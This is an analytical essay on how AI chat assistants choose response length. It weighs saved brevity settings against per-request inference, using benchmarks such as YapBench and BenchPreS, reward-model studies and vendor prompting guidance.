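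Training can reduce the problem. *DIAL* (2026), which tests a method of steering a model's style, found that a style instruction given only in the first turn weakened over a ten-turn conversation, even with the new method. When the researchers put one to four unrelated turns before half of their training examples, the style held up much better. Training a model to follow an instruction only in its next reply does not teach it to keep following that instruction in later ones. This makes Simo's claim that GPT‑5.1 follows instructions over more turns plausible, even without published figures.

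### The scorers used in training

Developers train chat models partly with reward models, which score possible answers in place of human raters. Training then makes the chat model more likely to produce higher-scoring answers. Human raters often prefer long answers, and reward models can give long answers higher scores too.

Suppose a training prompt contains "this user prefers brief answers" and the git question, and the chat model produces a one-line answer and a three-paragraph answer. A scorer that takes account of the preference gives the one-line answer the higher score, but gives the three-paragraph answer the higher score when the prompt asks for full explanations. The chat model therefore learns to take the preference into account. A scorer that ignores the preference and favors detailed answers gives the three-paragraph answer the higher score in both cases, so the chat model learns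 to write at length whatever the user has stated.

*EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well scorers use a stated profile. It used 288 artificial users, each with a set of values drawn from a real survey respondent and style preferences for verbosity, reading difficulty, confidence and warmth. The scorers picked which of two answers suited the user. Four of the six scorers were general language models acting as judges, and two were reward models built for the purpose. The experiment included 165,888 comparisons.

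With no profile, five of the six scorers leaned towards the more verbose answer, while Gemini‑2.5‑Flash clearly preferred the concise one. If a company trained a chat model with one of those five, the model would give long answers by default, and users who want short ones would depend on the scorer detecting their preference.

The best scorer chose correctly just under 75% of the time with the full profile, which had about 200 statements of values and four of style, and more than 99% of the time with only the relevant preferences. The second figure is partly due to the study's design, because Ghate and colleagues kept only conversations in which GPT‑4.1 chose correctly from the relevant information alone. The gap still shows that the scorers could recognise the right answer but were worse at identifying which preference applied when the profile was long.

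The 75% covers values as well as style, so it doesn't measure how well scorers follow length preferences alone. Accuracy was similar for verbosity, reading difficulty and confidence, and about three points lower for warmth. When a user's values favoured one answer and their style preference favoured the other, all six scorers tended to follow the style preference. Scorers therefore respond to a request for brevity, perhaps more readily than to a statement about someone's beliefs.

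A scorer that is wrong a quarter of the time would weaken training but not make it useless, because it would still favour the right answer in three comparisons out of four. The damage would be worse if the errors favoured verbose answers, because they would then mainly affect people who asked for short ones. This is still an inference, because Ghate and colleagues tested scorers on fixed pairs of answers and didn't train a chat model with them, and the large companies don't publish the scorers they use.

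### The preferences that models follow best

Numerical limits are easier to train on because a few lines of code can count words. A developer can automatically reward a model for staying under 50 words, but rewarding it for being "concise" requires a person or a model to judge what counts as concise for that question. This may partly explain why models follow numerical limits so much more closely. The need for judgment also makes "concise" harder to test. Canaverde and colleagues discarded instructions on which their judges often disagreed, such as "Write a creative response", and might have discarded a bare request for concision for the same reason.

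Developers can use the same check after training. Retkowski and Waibel used software to count the words in each summary. If the count was too far from the target, the software sent it to the model with a prompt to revise. One revision raised the share of summaries close enough to the target from 80% to 98% for 50 words, and from 27% to 57% for 200 words. This takes extra time and computation, and a chat app would have to hold back the answer until it had finished checking.

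Kalibhat, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits*, used a language model to look for prompt wording that brings answers within a word limit. The model made small changes to prompts, recorded which ones worked, and condensed the results into a list of good and bad strategies. Explicit numbers, maximums, ranges and sentence limits worked. Asking for brevity helped most when the prompt also gave a clear target.

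So models are most likely to follow a length preference that sets a low maximum in words or sentences, appears close to the question, and has few other instructions beside it. Such a limit is awkward as a standing setting, which has to suit requests its author hasn't anticipated. "At most 50 words" works well for the developer's git questions but badly when the same developer asks about tax. "Be concise" is reasonable for both, but leaves the model to decide what it means each time.

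A user can combine the two by applying the number to only one subject, as in "for git questions, give the command and at most one sentence". But writing a separate rule for each subject soon produces a long list, and Canaverde and colleagues found that models lose track of even three instructions over a long conversation.

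## The case for judging length from each request

Even a well-chosen standing setting is wrong for some requests, since a developer who wants one line about a git command may want a full page before deciding whether to have surgery. A competent human assistant doesn't need a list of rules to know that an employer who asks for a phone number wants only the number, while one who asks whether to sign a lease needs to hear about the clauses that matter. People who favour per-request inference want the model to judge length in the same way, and Simo's remark that most users want one assistant that adapts to the context supports them.

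The model also chooses a length after reading the request, which nobody writing a setting in advance can do. Research cited in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* found that people prefer simple explanations for simple events and want complex ones only when the event requires them. If that holds for chat answers, the right length depends largely on the request.

### Cues in the git question

The most obvious cue to the right length is the kind of question. A request for a command, a date or a unit conversion can be answered fully in a few words, while a request for a plan or a comparison can't. "How do I undo my last git commit?" looks like a request for a command, which suggests a one-line answer.

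The wording of a request can show how much the user knows. Someone who types "soft reset to drop HEAD, keep index?" already knows git's vocabulary and probably wants a yes. Someone who types "I saved something wrong in git, how do I take it back?" may not know what a commit is. Phrases like "quick question" and "walk me through it" can also indicate fairly directly how long an answer the user wants.

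The stakes can outweigh both. If the user adds "I just committed our database password", even the ten-year developer needs more than a command. Once the commit has reached a shared repository, undoing it doesn't make the password secret again, so the answer also has to say to change the password.

Earlier messages can settle points that the question leaves open. Suppose the user has pasted `git status` output that includes the line "Your branch is ahead of 'origin/main' by 1 commit." The commit is almost certainly still local, so the model can leave out the advice about pushed commits. A coding agent can check this by running `git status` itself.

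Anthropic's models already use some of these cues. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8*, that model adjusts the length of its response to how complex it judges the task to be, rather than keeping to a fixed verbosity. It usually gives short answers for simple lookups and much longer ones for open-ended analysis. Anthropic mentions only task complexity here, not what the reader knows.

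### The cut to Claude Code's system prompt

In mid-2026 Anthropic removed more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, reported no measurable loss on the company's coding evaluations in Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026). In one heading, Shihipar contrasts the old practice of giving Claude rules with the new practice of letting it use judgement.

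Shihipar's main example of a discarded rule is about length. The old prompt told Claude to write no code comments by default, and to keep any it did write to "one short line max". This was wrong for users who had their own preferences about documentation, and for complex code that needs a longer explanation. Anthropic had accepted these errors because older models often wrote incorrect comments without the rule. The rule also clashed with other instructions. In transcripts of Anthropic's own use, a single request could include both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments".

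Cat Wu, also on the Claude Code team, gave a more general reason in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026). The team had found instructions that were right about 90% of the time, but the model received them every time. A user's "be brief" has the same flaw if it suits only nine requests in ten, because the model also receives it with the tenth.

The new prompt still has a rule about comments, which tells Claude to write code that "reads like the surrounding code", including how densely that code is commented. So Claude should write more comments in a heavily commented file and fewer in a sparse one. Anthropic replaced a fixed length with an instruction to infer the right length from the surrounding code. This works well for code because Claude can match the existing project, but a question in a new chat has no surrounding text to match.

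The cut is weaker evidence about chat answers than the 80% figure might suggest. The length rule that Shihipar quotes governs comments in code, and the post doesn't discuss the length of replies to the user. Coding evaluations mostly test whether the program works, and a program with too many comments works just as well. Wu said the team had begun by optimising for capability and was still building tests for behaviour that annoys users. Older models also keep the full prompt, because Anthropic doesn't trust their judgement as much. In August, within weeks of Shihipar's post, Anthropic added the Concise style to Claude Code, which suggests it didn't expect the model's judgement alone to give every programmer the right length of reply.

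### YapBench

If models are good at judging length from the request, they should at least be brief when a short answer is clearly enough. A team at the company tabularis.ai tested this in January 2026 with YapBench, the benchmark introduced in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*

YapBench has 304 "brevity-ideal" prompts. A prompt qualifies if a short, self-contained answer is enough and reviewers can agree on what that answer is. For each prompt the team wrote a baseline, the shortest answer that is still correct, clear and sufficient. They rewrote or removed prompts that caused repeated disagreement about the baseline. The prompts fall into three categories:

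- Minimal or ambiguous input (60 prompts), such as ":):):)", "fix this" or "42". The baseline is a short request for clarification or an acknowledgement.
- Short factual questions (126 prompts), such as "Who wrote 1984?" The baseline is a word, a number or a short phrase.
- One-line coding tasks (118 prompts), including git commands. The baseline is the bare line of code.

The YapScore for a prompt is the number of characters by which the model's answer exceeds the baseline, or zero if the answer is shorter. For "Count lines in file.txt", the baseline is `wc -l file.txt`, which has 14 characters. An answer that also explains the command and its output has 173 characters, so it scores 159. The YapIndex is the average of a model's median scores in the three categories, and a lower index means less excess text.

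The team ran 76 models, counting versions with and without reasoning separately, and gave them no system prompt or earlier conversation. These are some of the results, in excess characters:

| Model | Ambiguous input | Short facts | One-line code | YapIndex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT‑3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 23 |
| GPT‑4 | 44 | 28 | 82 | 51 |
| GLM‑4.7 | 139 | 59 | 2 | 66 |
| GPT‑5.2 | 190 | 50 | 21 | 87 |
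| Claude Opus 4.5 | 218 | 51 | 23 | 97 |
| GPT‑5 | 273 | 9 | 21 | 101 |
| Grok 4 | 129 | 248 | 2 | 126 |
| GPT‑4o | 58 | 49 | 396 | 167 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 335 | 87 | 257 | 226 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 284 | 130 | 442 | 285 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 391 | 196 | 1,033 | 540 |
| GLM‑4.5 | 1,200 | 986 | 2,096 | 1,427 |

GPT‑3.5 Turbo, from 2023, had the lowest index, and GLM‑4.5, from 2025, had the highest. Among the 57 models with known release dates, newer ones were slightly wordier, with a correlation of 0.21. A correlation at least this strong would arise by chance more than one time in ten in a sample of this size, so the data don't establish a trend in either direction.

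Within some families, though, newer models were much terser. The index fell from 1,427 for GLM‑4.5 to 66 for GLM‑4.7, and from 540 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 226 for Gemini 3 Pro. Claude Opus 4.5 was also terser than the smaller Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Companies can evidently train a capable model to be brief on simple requests, but greater capability alone doesn't make a model brief.

Reasoning before answering doesn't reliably reduce verbosity either. It barely changed the index of Claude Opus 4.5 (97 without reasoning, 99 with) or GPT‑5.2 (87 and 90). It halved the index of DeepSeek V3.2, from 426 to 215, but tripled that of Alibaba's Qwen-Plus, from 267 to 800.

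Models' verbosity also varied a great deal between categories. GPT‑5 was nearly minimal on factual questions but wrote hundreds of extra characters when it had almost nothing to respond to. Given only the number 42, Gemini 3 Flash discussed Douglas Adams, molybdenum, rainbows and the baseball player Jackie Robinson. When asked for the git command that displays the status of the working directory, Claude Sonnet 4.5 added a heading, an explanation, sample output and a list of variations, though `git status` would have been enough.

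YapBench has a serious weakness as a test of judgement, because it includes no requests that need a long answer. A model that was brief about everything, including medical decisions, would get an excellent score. GPT‑3.5 Turbo's first place therefore doesn't show that it judges requests well. The team plans to add prompts that need detail as a control. The scoring also doesn't check correctness, on the grounds that nearly any chat model can answer the factual and coding prompts.

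The poor scores are more informative because these prompts are the easiest cases for inferring length from the request. Reviewers agreed on a short answer, and the wording made the task clear. A model that adds 400 characters to a one-line command has either misread the request or adds explanations by default. The second seems more likely, given how much models from the same company differ.

### Length in newer models

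Later evidence shows that models also tend to write more than experts on harder tasks. *Legal Research Bench* (October 2026) compares AI agents' answers to legal research questions with experts' reference answers, which average 536 words. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged about 2,320 words. GPT‑5.4‑mini, at about 350, was the only model below the experts' average.

Among the models tested, those that wrote longer answers tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of about 0.7. This is probably because stronger models tend to write more, since GPT‑5.5 had the second-highest accuracy with one of the shortest averages, about 990 words. In the public answers, most of the extra length appeared to come from section headings, background, and step-by-step explanations of undisputed legal points. Some readers, such as law students, would want that material, but the experts reached complete and correct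 answers without it, so the difficulty of the questions didn't require it.

Anthropic's guides to its models show that responses have become shorter in some releases and longer in others. Claude Opus 4.7 was less verbose by default than Opus 4.6, according to *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code*. Anthropic describes both Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 as fitting length to the complexity of the task. But Claude Opus 5's default answers are longer than those of earlier Opus models, as Anthropic acknowledges in *Prompting Claude Opus 5*, and telling the model to put less effort into thinking doesn't reliably shorten them. In multi-turn safety tests, Anthropic found Opus 5's responses "lengthier and more detailed than is desirable".

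According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, the model can also elaborate beyond what a task needs, for instance by surveying options it won't pursue. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, its successor, Fable 5.1, tends to tell the user too little between steps during long agentic work. For Opus 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic recommends a short instruction to be concise. So Anthropic, the company that has relied most publicly on its models' judgement, still advises developers to state a length preference where that judgement is wrong.

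### Predicting the right length from the question

Models may write too much even when the request contains enough information to choose a better length. Poddar, Koley and colleagues (2025), in *Brevity is the soul of sustainability*, tested how well a separate program could predict the right length from the question. They wanted to reduce energy use, which depends heavily on how much text a model generates.

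The researchers first gave 12 models about 1,000 questions from each of five collections, mostly factual or procedural, with reference answers averaging between 4 and 68 tokens. In nearly every case the models wrote much more. On questions about tweets, where the reference answers averaged 4 tokens, GPT‑4o mini averaged 23 and Llama 3.1 8B averaged 395. The researchers then marked up 500 answers by hand. About 42% of the text was the core answer, 21% was additional helpful information, 11.5% was explanation, 5% was conversational phrases such as "I hope that helps!", and 18% was irrelevant.

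The predictor was DeBERTa‑v3‑large, a small language model trained on 25,000 other questions from the same collections to estimate the length of the reference answer from the question. The prompt included this estimate as "Answer within X words." In a comparison run, X was the true length of the reference answer, which no real assistant could know.

The predicted limit shortened the average answer by 53%, about as much as the true limit did, and reduced energy use by about 26%. Poddar and colleagues measured quality with ROUGE‑L, which scores how many words an answer has in common with the reference, in the same order. Recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer, and F1 balances recall against how much else the answer contains. The scores below are out of 100 and averaged over the ten open models in the study.

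| Instruction | Cut in length | F1 | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 15.5 | 52 |
| "Answer briefly." | about 38% | 20.3 | 49 |
| Within the predicted length | 53% | 20.0 | 44 |
| Within the true length | similar to predicted | 23.8 | 43 |
| "Only provide the minimal answer." | about 60% | 24.9 | 43 |

From the question alone, the predictor achieved a little over half of the F1 improvement that came from knowing the true length. This supports the claim that requests contain usable information about length. However, some of the predictor's accuracy may come from recognising which collection a question belongs to, because it trained on the same five collections. For example, a question about a tweet nearly always has a very short reference answer. Real users' questions don't come sorted into collections like these.

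The fixed instruction "Answer briefly" matched the predictor on F1, and "Only provide the minimal answer" beat even the true length. This weakens the case for inferring length from each question, but it may not apply widely. All five collections consist mainly of questions with short answers, so one instruction to be brief suits nearly all of them. A user who also asks for medical advice and essay feedback would probably benefit more from a prediction for each question.

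The lower recall means the shorter answers left out some of the reference's wording. ROUGE‑L compares words, not meaning, so it can't show whether readers lost anything they needed. In one example, Google's Gemma 2 9B was asked to convert 29 cm to metres. The default answer explained the conversion in several steps, "Answer briefly" produced "0.29 m", and the instruction to give only the minimal answer produced "0.29", without the unit. The models were small and are now old, and much of what they cut was irrelevant text that a current model wouldn't write.

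### Readers the question doesn't identify

The main difficulty would remain even with a better predictor, because people who type the same question can want answers of different lengths. Suppose four in five people who ask how to undo a git commit want 5 words and the fifth wants 150. A predictor that sees only the question has to give one number for all of them. If it is trained to minimise squared error, the best number is the average, 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 150 = 34 words, which none of them wants. More training data would only make the estimate of that average more accurate.

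The study's "true" length doesn't solve this, because it is the length of one reference answer, written or chosen without a particular reader in mind. Poddar and colleagues recognise that users can want different lengths for the same question, and leave personalisation to future work.

Anthropic's guidance for Fable 5 has a sensible test for what to leave out of an answer: "drop details that don't change what the reader would do next". For the git question, the result depends on the reader. A warning about pushed commits wouldn't change what the developer does, because they would have checked anyway, but it may change what the student does. The model can apply the test only if it has some idea of what the reader would do without the warning.

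When the request doesn't contain this information, the model assumes something typical. Anthropic's *A Field Guide to Claude Fable* warns that if instructions are too vague, Claude will often make assumptions based on industry best practices, which may not fit the task. Claude probably makes similar assumptions about length.

Earlier research summarised in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* also found that models tend to write more when they are less sure of the answer, and that these longer answers are often less accurate. A long reply to the git question may therefore reflect the model's uncertainty about git rather than a judgement about the reader.

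### Answering briefly and offering more

Supporters of inference reply that the model doesn't have to identify the reader in advance if it gives a short answer and offers to expand it. The developer can take the command and leave, and the student can accept the offer. Poddar and colleagues recommend a similar approach, in which answers are short by default and users ask for more when they want it.

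In one of their examples, Gemma 2 9B was asked to explain briefly how to connect an iPhone to an LG television. It gave three steps and ended with "Let me know if you need detailed instructions!" But the first step was to enable Miracast, a wireless display standard that iPhones don't support. A user who accepted the offer might have got more detail about a step that couldn't help.

A short answer means an extra turn for everyone who needs the longer one. Suppose the developer loses 5 seconds skimming past an explanation, while the student loses 20 seconds asking for one and waiting for it. If *p* is the share of users who need the explanation, users lose an average of 20*p* seconds per question when the assistant answers briefly, and 5(1 − *p*) seconds when it explains straight away. The two are equal when *p* is 0.2, so with these invented but plausible times, the short answer saves time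 overall only if fewer than one user in five needs the explanation.

Extra turns can also use more computation than they save. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 tends to use more tokens in interactive coding sessions, mainly because it reasons more after each user message. The extra reasoning can help in a long session, but when users supply a vague request's missing details over several messages, efficiency tends to fall, and sometimes quality does too. Anthropic advises developers to put the whole task, with its purpose and constraints, in the first message.

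The timing of the offer also matters. Wu said that people dislike it when Claude Code reports finishing two of five parts and asks whether to continue, because they had already asked for all five. Anthropic's instructions for unattended work with Fable 5 similarly allow offers of follow-ups after the task is complete, but not a "Want me to…?" halfway through, which stops the work until somebody comes back.

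Offers also take up space in every reply. "Want the risks explained too?" is 29 characters long, which is more than Claude Opus 4.5's median excess on YapBench's coding prompts. Users who never accept these offers would soon see them as padding. Poddar and colleagues count phrases like "Let me know if you need anything else" as conversational text that a model could drop.

The time calculation leaves out students who don't know there is a risk to ask about, and a general offer of more detail doesn't help them. An offer that names the problem, such as "Have you already pushed this commit? If so, don't run this yet", gives the student a reason to reply and takes the developer about two seconds to read. Covering every possible complication this way would make the answer long again, so the model has to judge which mistakes are likely and which would be hard to reverse.

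## The case for a setting that each request can override

A user who has saved "be brief" and then asks for a walk-through wants a long answer this time but still prefers short ones in general. An assistant can accommodate both preferences by treating the setting as a starting estimate and the request as further evidence. An explicit length in the message, such as "in two paragraphs", is binding unless a developer's limit takes priority.

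The defaults in OpenAI's Model Spec work similarly. One discourages abuse, for example, but the assistant should generally roast a user who asks for it. The leaked "oververbosity" number is also only a default.

### Weighing the setting against the request

A simple model shows how the two sources could combine. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and no company has said that its assistant works this way. Suppose a user's setting corresponds to answers of *s* words. The length the user wants varies from one request to the next around *s*, with standard deviation *a*. The assistant also estimates a length *x* from the request, with a typical error of *b*. If the two errors are independent and normally distributed, the best estimate of the wanted length is

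(*s*/*a*² + *x*/*b*²) / (1/*a*² + 1/*b*²)

and its typical error is 1/√(1/*a*² + 1/*b*²). The more reliable source gets more weight. Take a setting of 80 words, a request that seems to need 300, and a *b* of 100:

| Variation in wanted length (*a*) | Weight on the setting | Best estimate | Typical error | Error using the setting alone | Error using the request alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 words | 74% | 138 words | 51 | 60 | 100 |
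| 200 words | 20% | 256 words | 89 | 200 | 100 |

The first row could describe a developer who asks almost entirely about git commands, and the second a developer who also asks about tax and surgery. Both have saved "Be brief" and sent the same request, but the second should get an answer nearly twice as long. The assistant can't tell from the setting which developer it is dealing with. A user can supply some of that information by adding "always" or "usually".

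Combining the two sources gives a typical error only modestly lower than using the better one alone, by 14% in the first row and 11% in the second. The larger benefit is that the assistant avoids relying entirely on the wrong source. If it always followed the setting, its typical error with the second developer would be 200 words, more than double the error from combining the sources.

An explicit length fits the same formula. If the user writes "about 300 words", *b* might fall to 5. The best estimate in the first row then becomes 298 words, so the setting has almost no influence.

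The formula counts a surplus word and a missing word as equally bad. If a missing word is three times as bad for the reader as a surplus one, the assistant in the first row should aim for about 173 words instead of 138. The longer target might suit the student better than the developer, because the student could lose work if the answer leaves out a warning.

The errors may also be correlated. If a student saved "be brief" before taking up programming and then asks the git question in eight plain words, both signals suggest too short an answer. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the best estimate in the first row drops to 97 words and the typical error rises to almost 60, so the request adds hardly any information beyond the setting.

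Word count is also only a rough measure of elaboration. A 60-word answer that includes the warning about pushed commits would serve the student better than a 138-word answer that leaves it out.

Taking a weighted average of the two lengths can be the wrong response, because a walk-through that needs 300 words may be useless at 138. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that store preferences, has the model choose between ignoring a preference, partly retaining it, and letting it dominate the answer. A weighted average always partly retains it. The size of the gap between the two sources can help the assistant choose. In the first row they differ by 220 words, when they would typically differ by about 117, which suggests that the user didn't have this kind of request in mind when they wrote the setting.

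### Cursor's mixed settings

The code editor Cursor needed short messages and fuller code from the same model. According to OpenAI's prompting guide for GPT‑5, Cursor's team tested the model before release and found that it wrote too many status updates and summaries of finished work, which were relevant but interrupted the user. The model's code was too terse, with so many single-letter variable names that it was sometimes hard to read.

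Lowering verbosity everywhere would have helped with the messages but could have made the code even terser. The team set the verbosity parameter to low and added an instruction to the prompt: "Use high verbosity for writing code and code tools." They also used the prompt to request clear names, and comments where needed. OpenAI reports that status updates became concise and code changes much more readable, though it gives no measurements.

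This works because OpenAI trained GPT‑5 to treat the parameter as a default and to follow prompt instructions that override it in particular contexts. Cursor's users can also add their own rules, so a programmer who likes heavily commented code, or code with no comments, can adjust the editor's exception.

### Length rules for different tasks

Developers can also set a different default for each kind of request. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* (Singh and Okcular, 2025) includes a sample prompt that allows three to six sentences, or at most five bullet points, for a typical answer. A yes-or-no question with a short explanation gets at most two sentences. A complex task gets a short overview paragraph and up to five bullet points on what changed, where, the risks, the next steps and any open questions. The developer sets these lengths in advance, and the model classifies each request.

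Separate defaults help because the length a user wants varies less within one kind of task than across all tasks. Suppose half of a user's questions need answers of about 40 words and the other half about 300, with a standard deviation of 20 words in each group. A single setting at the average of 170 words would have a typical error of 132 words, while separate settings of 40 and 300 would each have a typical error of 20. However, a misclassified request would get an answer about 260 words too long or too short.

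These rules don't identify the reader. "How do I undo my last git commit?" would probably count as a typical question, so the developer and the student would both get three to six sentences. That is enough for the command and a warning, but more than the developer wants.

Exceptions that depend on judgement can also be hard to apply. Singh and Okcular's sample prompt for a research assistant makes detail the default "unless the user explicitly asks for brevity", an exception the model can recognise easily. The same prompt also calls for a very detailed, long answer unless the request is "extremely simplistic", and for background and context even on straightforward questions. The git question could count as either extremely simplistic or merely straightforward.

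Later guides from OpenAI also combine stated defaults with judgement. The *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* advises developers to keep words like "always" and "never" for things that must hold every time, such as safety rules and required fields, and to write decision rules for the rest. Its sample prompt tells the model to respect a user's request for a terse answer "unless there is a strong reason not to." A sample prompt for technical writing in the GPT‑6 guide tells the model to match its writing to the background knowledge that the user's message and context suggest.

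### "Unless I ask for more"

Users can write the compromise into their custom instructions. "Keep answers short unless I ask for more" sets both the usual length and the condition for changing it. Mistral AI suggests similar wording for other preferences, such as "Always respond in French unless I ask otherwise."

An exception written in advance covers only the cases its author thought of. Another of Mistral's samples tells the assistant to leave out disclaimers and caveats unless the user asks for medical, legal or financial advice. A student who copied it would still get caveats on a tax question but could lose the warning about pushed commits, because git isn't on the list. Adding "or unless I could lose work" would cover the git case but no doubt miss others.

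If a saved setting has no exceptions, the user may rely on a cue that the assistant doesn't treat as an override. Mistral warns that users will get inconsistent results if their instructions say to always respond in French but they ask in English and expect English back. Similarly, someone who has saved "be brief" might send a long, worried question about surgery. Its length and tone suggest that they want a full answer, but they haven't asked for one.

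Contradictory instructions can also make a model perform worse. OpenAI warned that they could harm GPT‑5 more than other models because it uses reasoning to try to reconcile them. In OpenAI's example, a medical practice's assistant is told to look up the patient before doing anything else, but also to send emergencies straight to 911. OpenAI resolved this by adding an instruction to skip the lookup in an emergency. Adding "unless I ask for more" to a brevity setting similarly prevents a conflict with requests for longer answers.

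### Offers to update a preference

A user who overrides the same setting every day probably needs a different setting. In November 2025, OpenAI tested one way to find it, in which ChatGPT offered to save a style. If a developer had written "shorter, please" after several answers about git, ChatGPT could have offered to make its answers more concise from then on. The model infers the preference, but the setting changes only if the user agrees.

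The user's agreement matters because overrides are a biased sample of the lengths the user wants. Suppose an assistant gives 40 answers of about 80 words, and the user asks for more detail after four of them, each time wanting about 200 words. Based on those four alone, the setting should be 200 words, but if the user was content with the other 36, the average length they wanted is only 92. The assistant can't be sure the user was content, since people often put up with a poor answer without saying so, but the user knows. The user also knows whether the four requests had something in common, such as being about tax, in which case the general setting should stay as it is.

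It's unclear whether the offers continued after the test. OpenAI's help page for the released controls describes only menus that users change themselves. Those menus also lack the test's conciseness control, so ChatGPT would have to store an accepted offer of shorter answers elsewhere, perhaps as a saved memory.

ChatGPT's memory can adapt without first offering to do so. Embrace The Red's *How ChatGPT Remembers You*, a 2025 analysis on a security blog, found a section called "Assistant Response Preferences" in the memory material that ChatGPT reads with a conversation. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the self-updating version of memory keeps a broad summary of the user, while the older version keeps an explicit list of items. Some users can switch between the two. Because details drawn from past chats can change over time, OpenAI advises people to use saved memories for anything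 they want ChatGPT to always remember.

Silent adaptation suits people who never open a settings page, and it can follow a gradual change, such as a student needing less explanation each month. But a developer who asks for terse answers during one week of deadlines could still be getting them a month later. The developer might not find the cause in the memory summary, which can leave out details.

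Offers have a drawback too, because each one interrupts the user, and someone who has declined twice won't want a third. A designer could combine the approaches by letting the assistant adapt silently within a conversation and ask only before making the change permanent. The user could then also limit the change to one subject.

### Settings that give way too easily

A length setting has no effect if every detailed question overrides it. In the illustration, the user with varied needs set a length of 80 words and got 256. They might reasonably conclude that the assistant had ignored them, and they couldn't tell a deliberate override from a failure to follow instructions. The user who set the six-word rule had said "always", but GPT‑5 broke it to explain its travel suggestion, possibly because the question seemed to need reasons.

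One remedy is to let explicit requests, such as "walk me through it", override the setting completely, while a cue, such as a beginner's vocabulary, would justify only an extra sentence that prevents a serious mistake. The developer who chose "be brief" would then nearly always get a short answer, and the student with the same setting would still learn about `git revert`. The person worried about surgery would get too short an answer, because their message has every cue for a long one but doesn't explicitly request it.

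### Settings applied where they don't belong

The opposite failure is to apply a preference to requests it was never meant for. OpenAI has recognised this risk. Its *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* says the company uses information from the feature to improve its models, for instance by teaching them to adapt to a user's instructions "without overdoing it", but doesn't report how often the models do overdo it.

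*BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) measured this for preferences other than length. The researchers gave ten models the stored profiles of ten invented users. Each profile had about 152 entries, including five preferences on matters such as tone, format, emojis and nicknames. The models then wrote formal messages in 39 situations, such as resolving a discrepancy with a tax official. Three annotators had marked which preferences belonged in each message. For example, bold type may belong in a letter to the tax office, but a playful tone doesn't. The researchers kept only the cases on which all three annotators agreed.

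They tested four of the models a second time with an instruction to include suitable preferences and suppress unsuitable ones:

| Model | Unsuitable preferences applied | With the instruction | Suitable preferences applied | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86% | 13% | 89% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61% | 41% | 88% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 14% | 88% | 85% |
| GPT‑5.2 | 41% | 22% | 87% | 87% |

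One loan application opened with "Hey there, Financial Wizard!" because a stored preference was applied where it didn't suit the task. Every model could list all the stored preferences when asked, so poor recall doesn't explain the failures to apply suitable ones. The small, older Mistral 7B applied only 38% of the unsuitable preferences, but it also applied only half of the suitable ones, as would happen with a setting that is too easily overridden.

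Yoon and colleagues conclude that models that follow preferences more strongly also misapply them more. That holds loosely across all ten models, but the four in the table applied suitable preferences at almost the same rate while differing by a factor of two in how often they applied unsuitable ones. A model can evidently follow preferences without applying them everywhere. The added instruction also helped, especially for Gemini and Claude, though GPT‑5.2 still misapplied about one preference in five.

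These results may not carry over directly to length, because a letter can be only slightly too short, whereas a joke in a tax letter is plainly wrong. Yoon and colleagues also ran the models through an API with a copy of OpenAI's September 2025 memory format, rather than in ChatGPT itself. OpenAI exempts email drafts from the preset chosen in ChatGPT, so at least that setting shouldn't affect such a letter.

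Over-application may occur partly because developers had little reason to look for it. According to *OP-Bench* (2026), another benchmark for this problem, earlier tests emphasised long-term memory and adaptation. A model could score well by remembering preferences even if its answers fitted the user's needs poorly.

### Deciding before writing

Models often use a stored preference even when they can correctly identify that it doesn't apply. In *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, Jang, Jun and Lee (2026) asked four open models, with 8 to 31 billion parameters, to label each stored preference "Apply" or "Suppress". On the BenchPreS cases, Google's Gemma 4 31B correctly labelled 99% of the preferences it should suppress. When it wrote the messages, another model rated how strongly those same preferences showed, and the average was 9.4 on a scale from 1 to 10.

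To find the cause, Jang and colleagues compared prompts that differed only in what the model would have to do after labelling the preferences: nothing, print "Task completed.", or write a personalised answer. Models were more likely to choose "Apply" when they would have to write an answer afterwards. The fixed phrase had little effect or made them slightly less likely to choose it. The models could still rank suitable preferences above unsuitable ones about as well as before, so they had become biased towards applying preferences in general.

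This suggests a practical fix, which Jang and colleagues tested. The model labels the preferences in a separate call, then receives its labels along with the writing task. On BenchPreS, Gemma's score for unsuitable preferences fell from 9.4 to 1.1, while its score for suitable ones stayed at 8.2. The fix worked less well on stated preferences from *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, where the unsuitable score fell from 8.3 to 5.2. Raising the reasoning budget instead, in OpenAI's open model GPT‑OSS‑20B, left the score almost unchanged.

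An assistant could make the same check for length by deciding whether "be brief" applies to a question before answering it. The extra call would take time, which matters most for the quick questions where people want brevity. A yes-or-no check would also help most in clear cases, such as a letter of condolence. The setting applies to the student's git question, but the assistant still has to decide whether to add a sentence.

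### Finding out which source won

When an answer is the wrong length, the user needs to know what to change. A 138-word answer could be a compromise between an 80-word setting and a request that seemed to need 300 words, or the assistant could have ignored the setting and judged that the question needed 138 words. Rewording "be brief" would help in the first case but not in the second.

The Sources list that can appear under a ChatGPT reply shows some of what influenced the reply. Depending on the source, the user may be able to correct it, delete it or mark it as not relevant. But the list doesn't show how much each source mattered or which one took priority.

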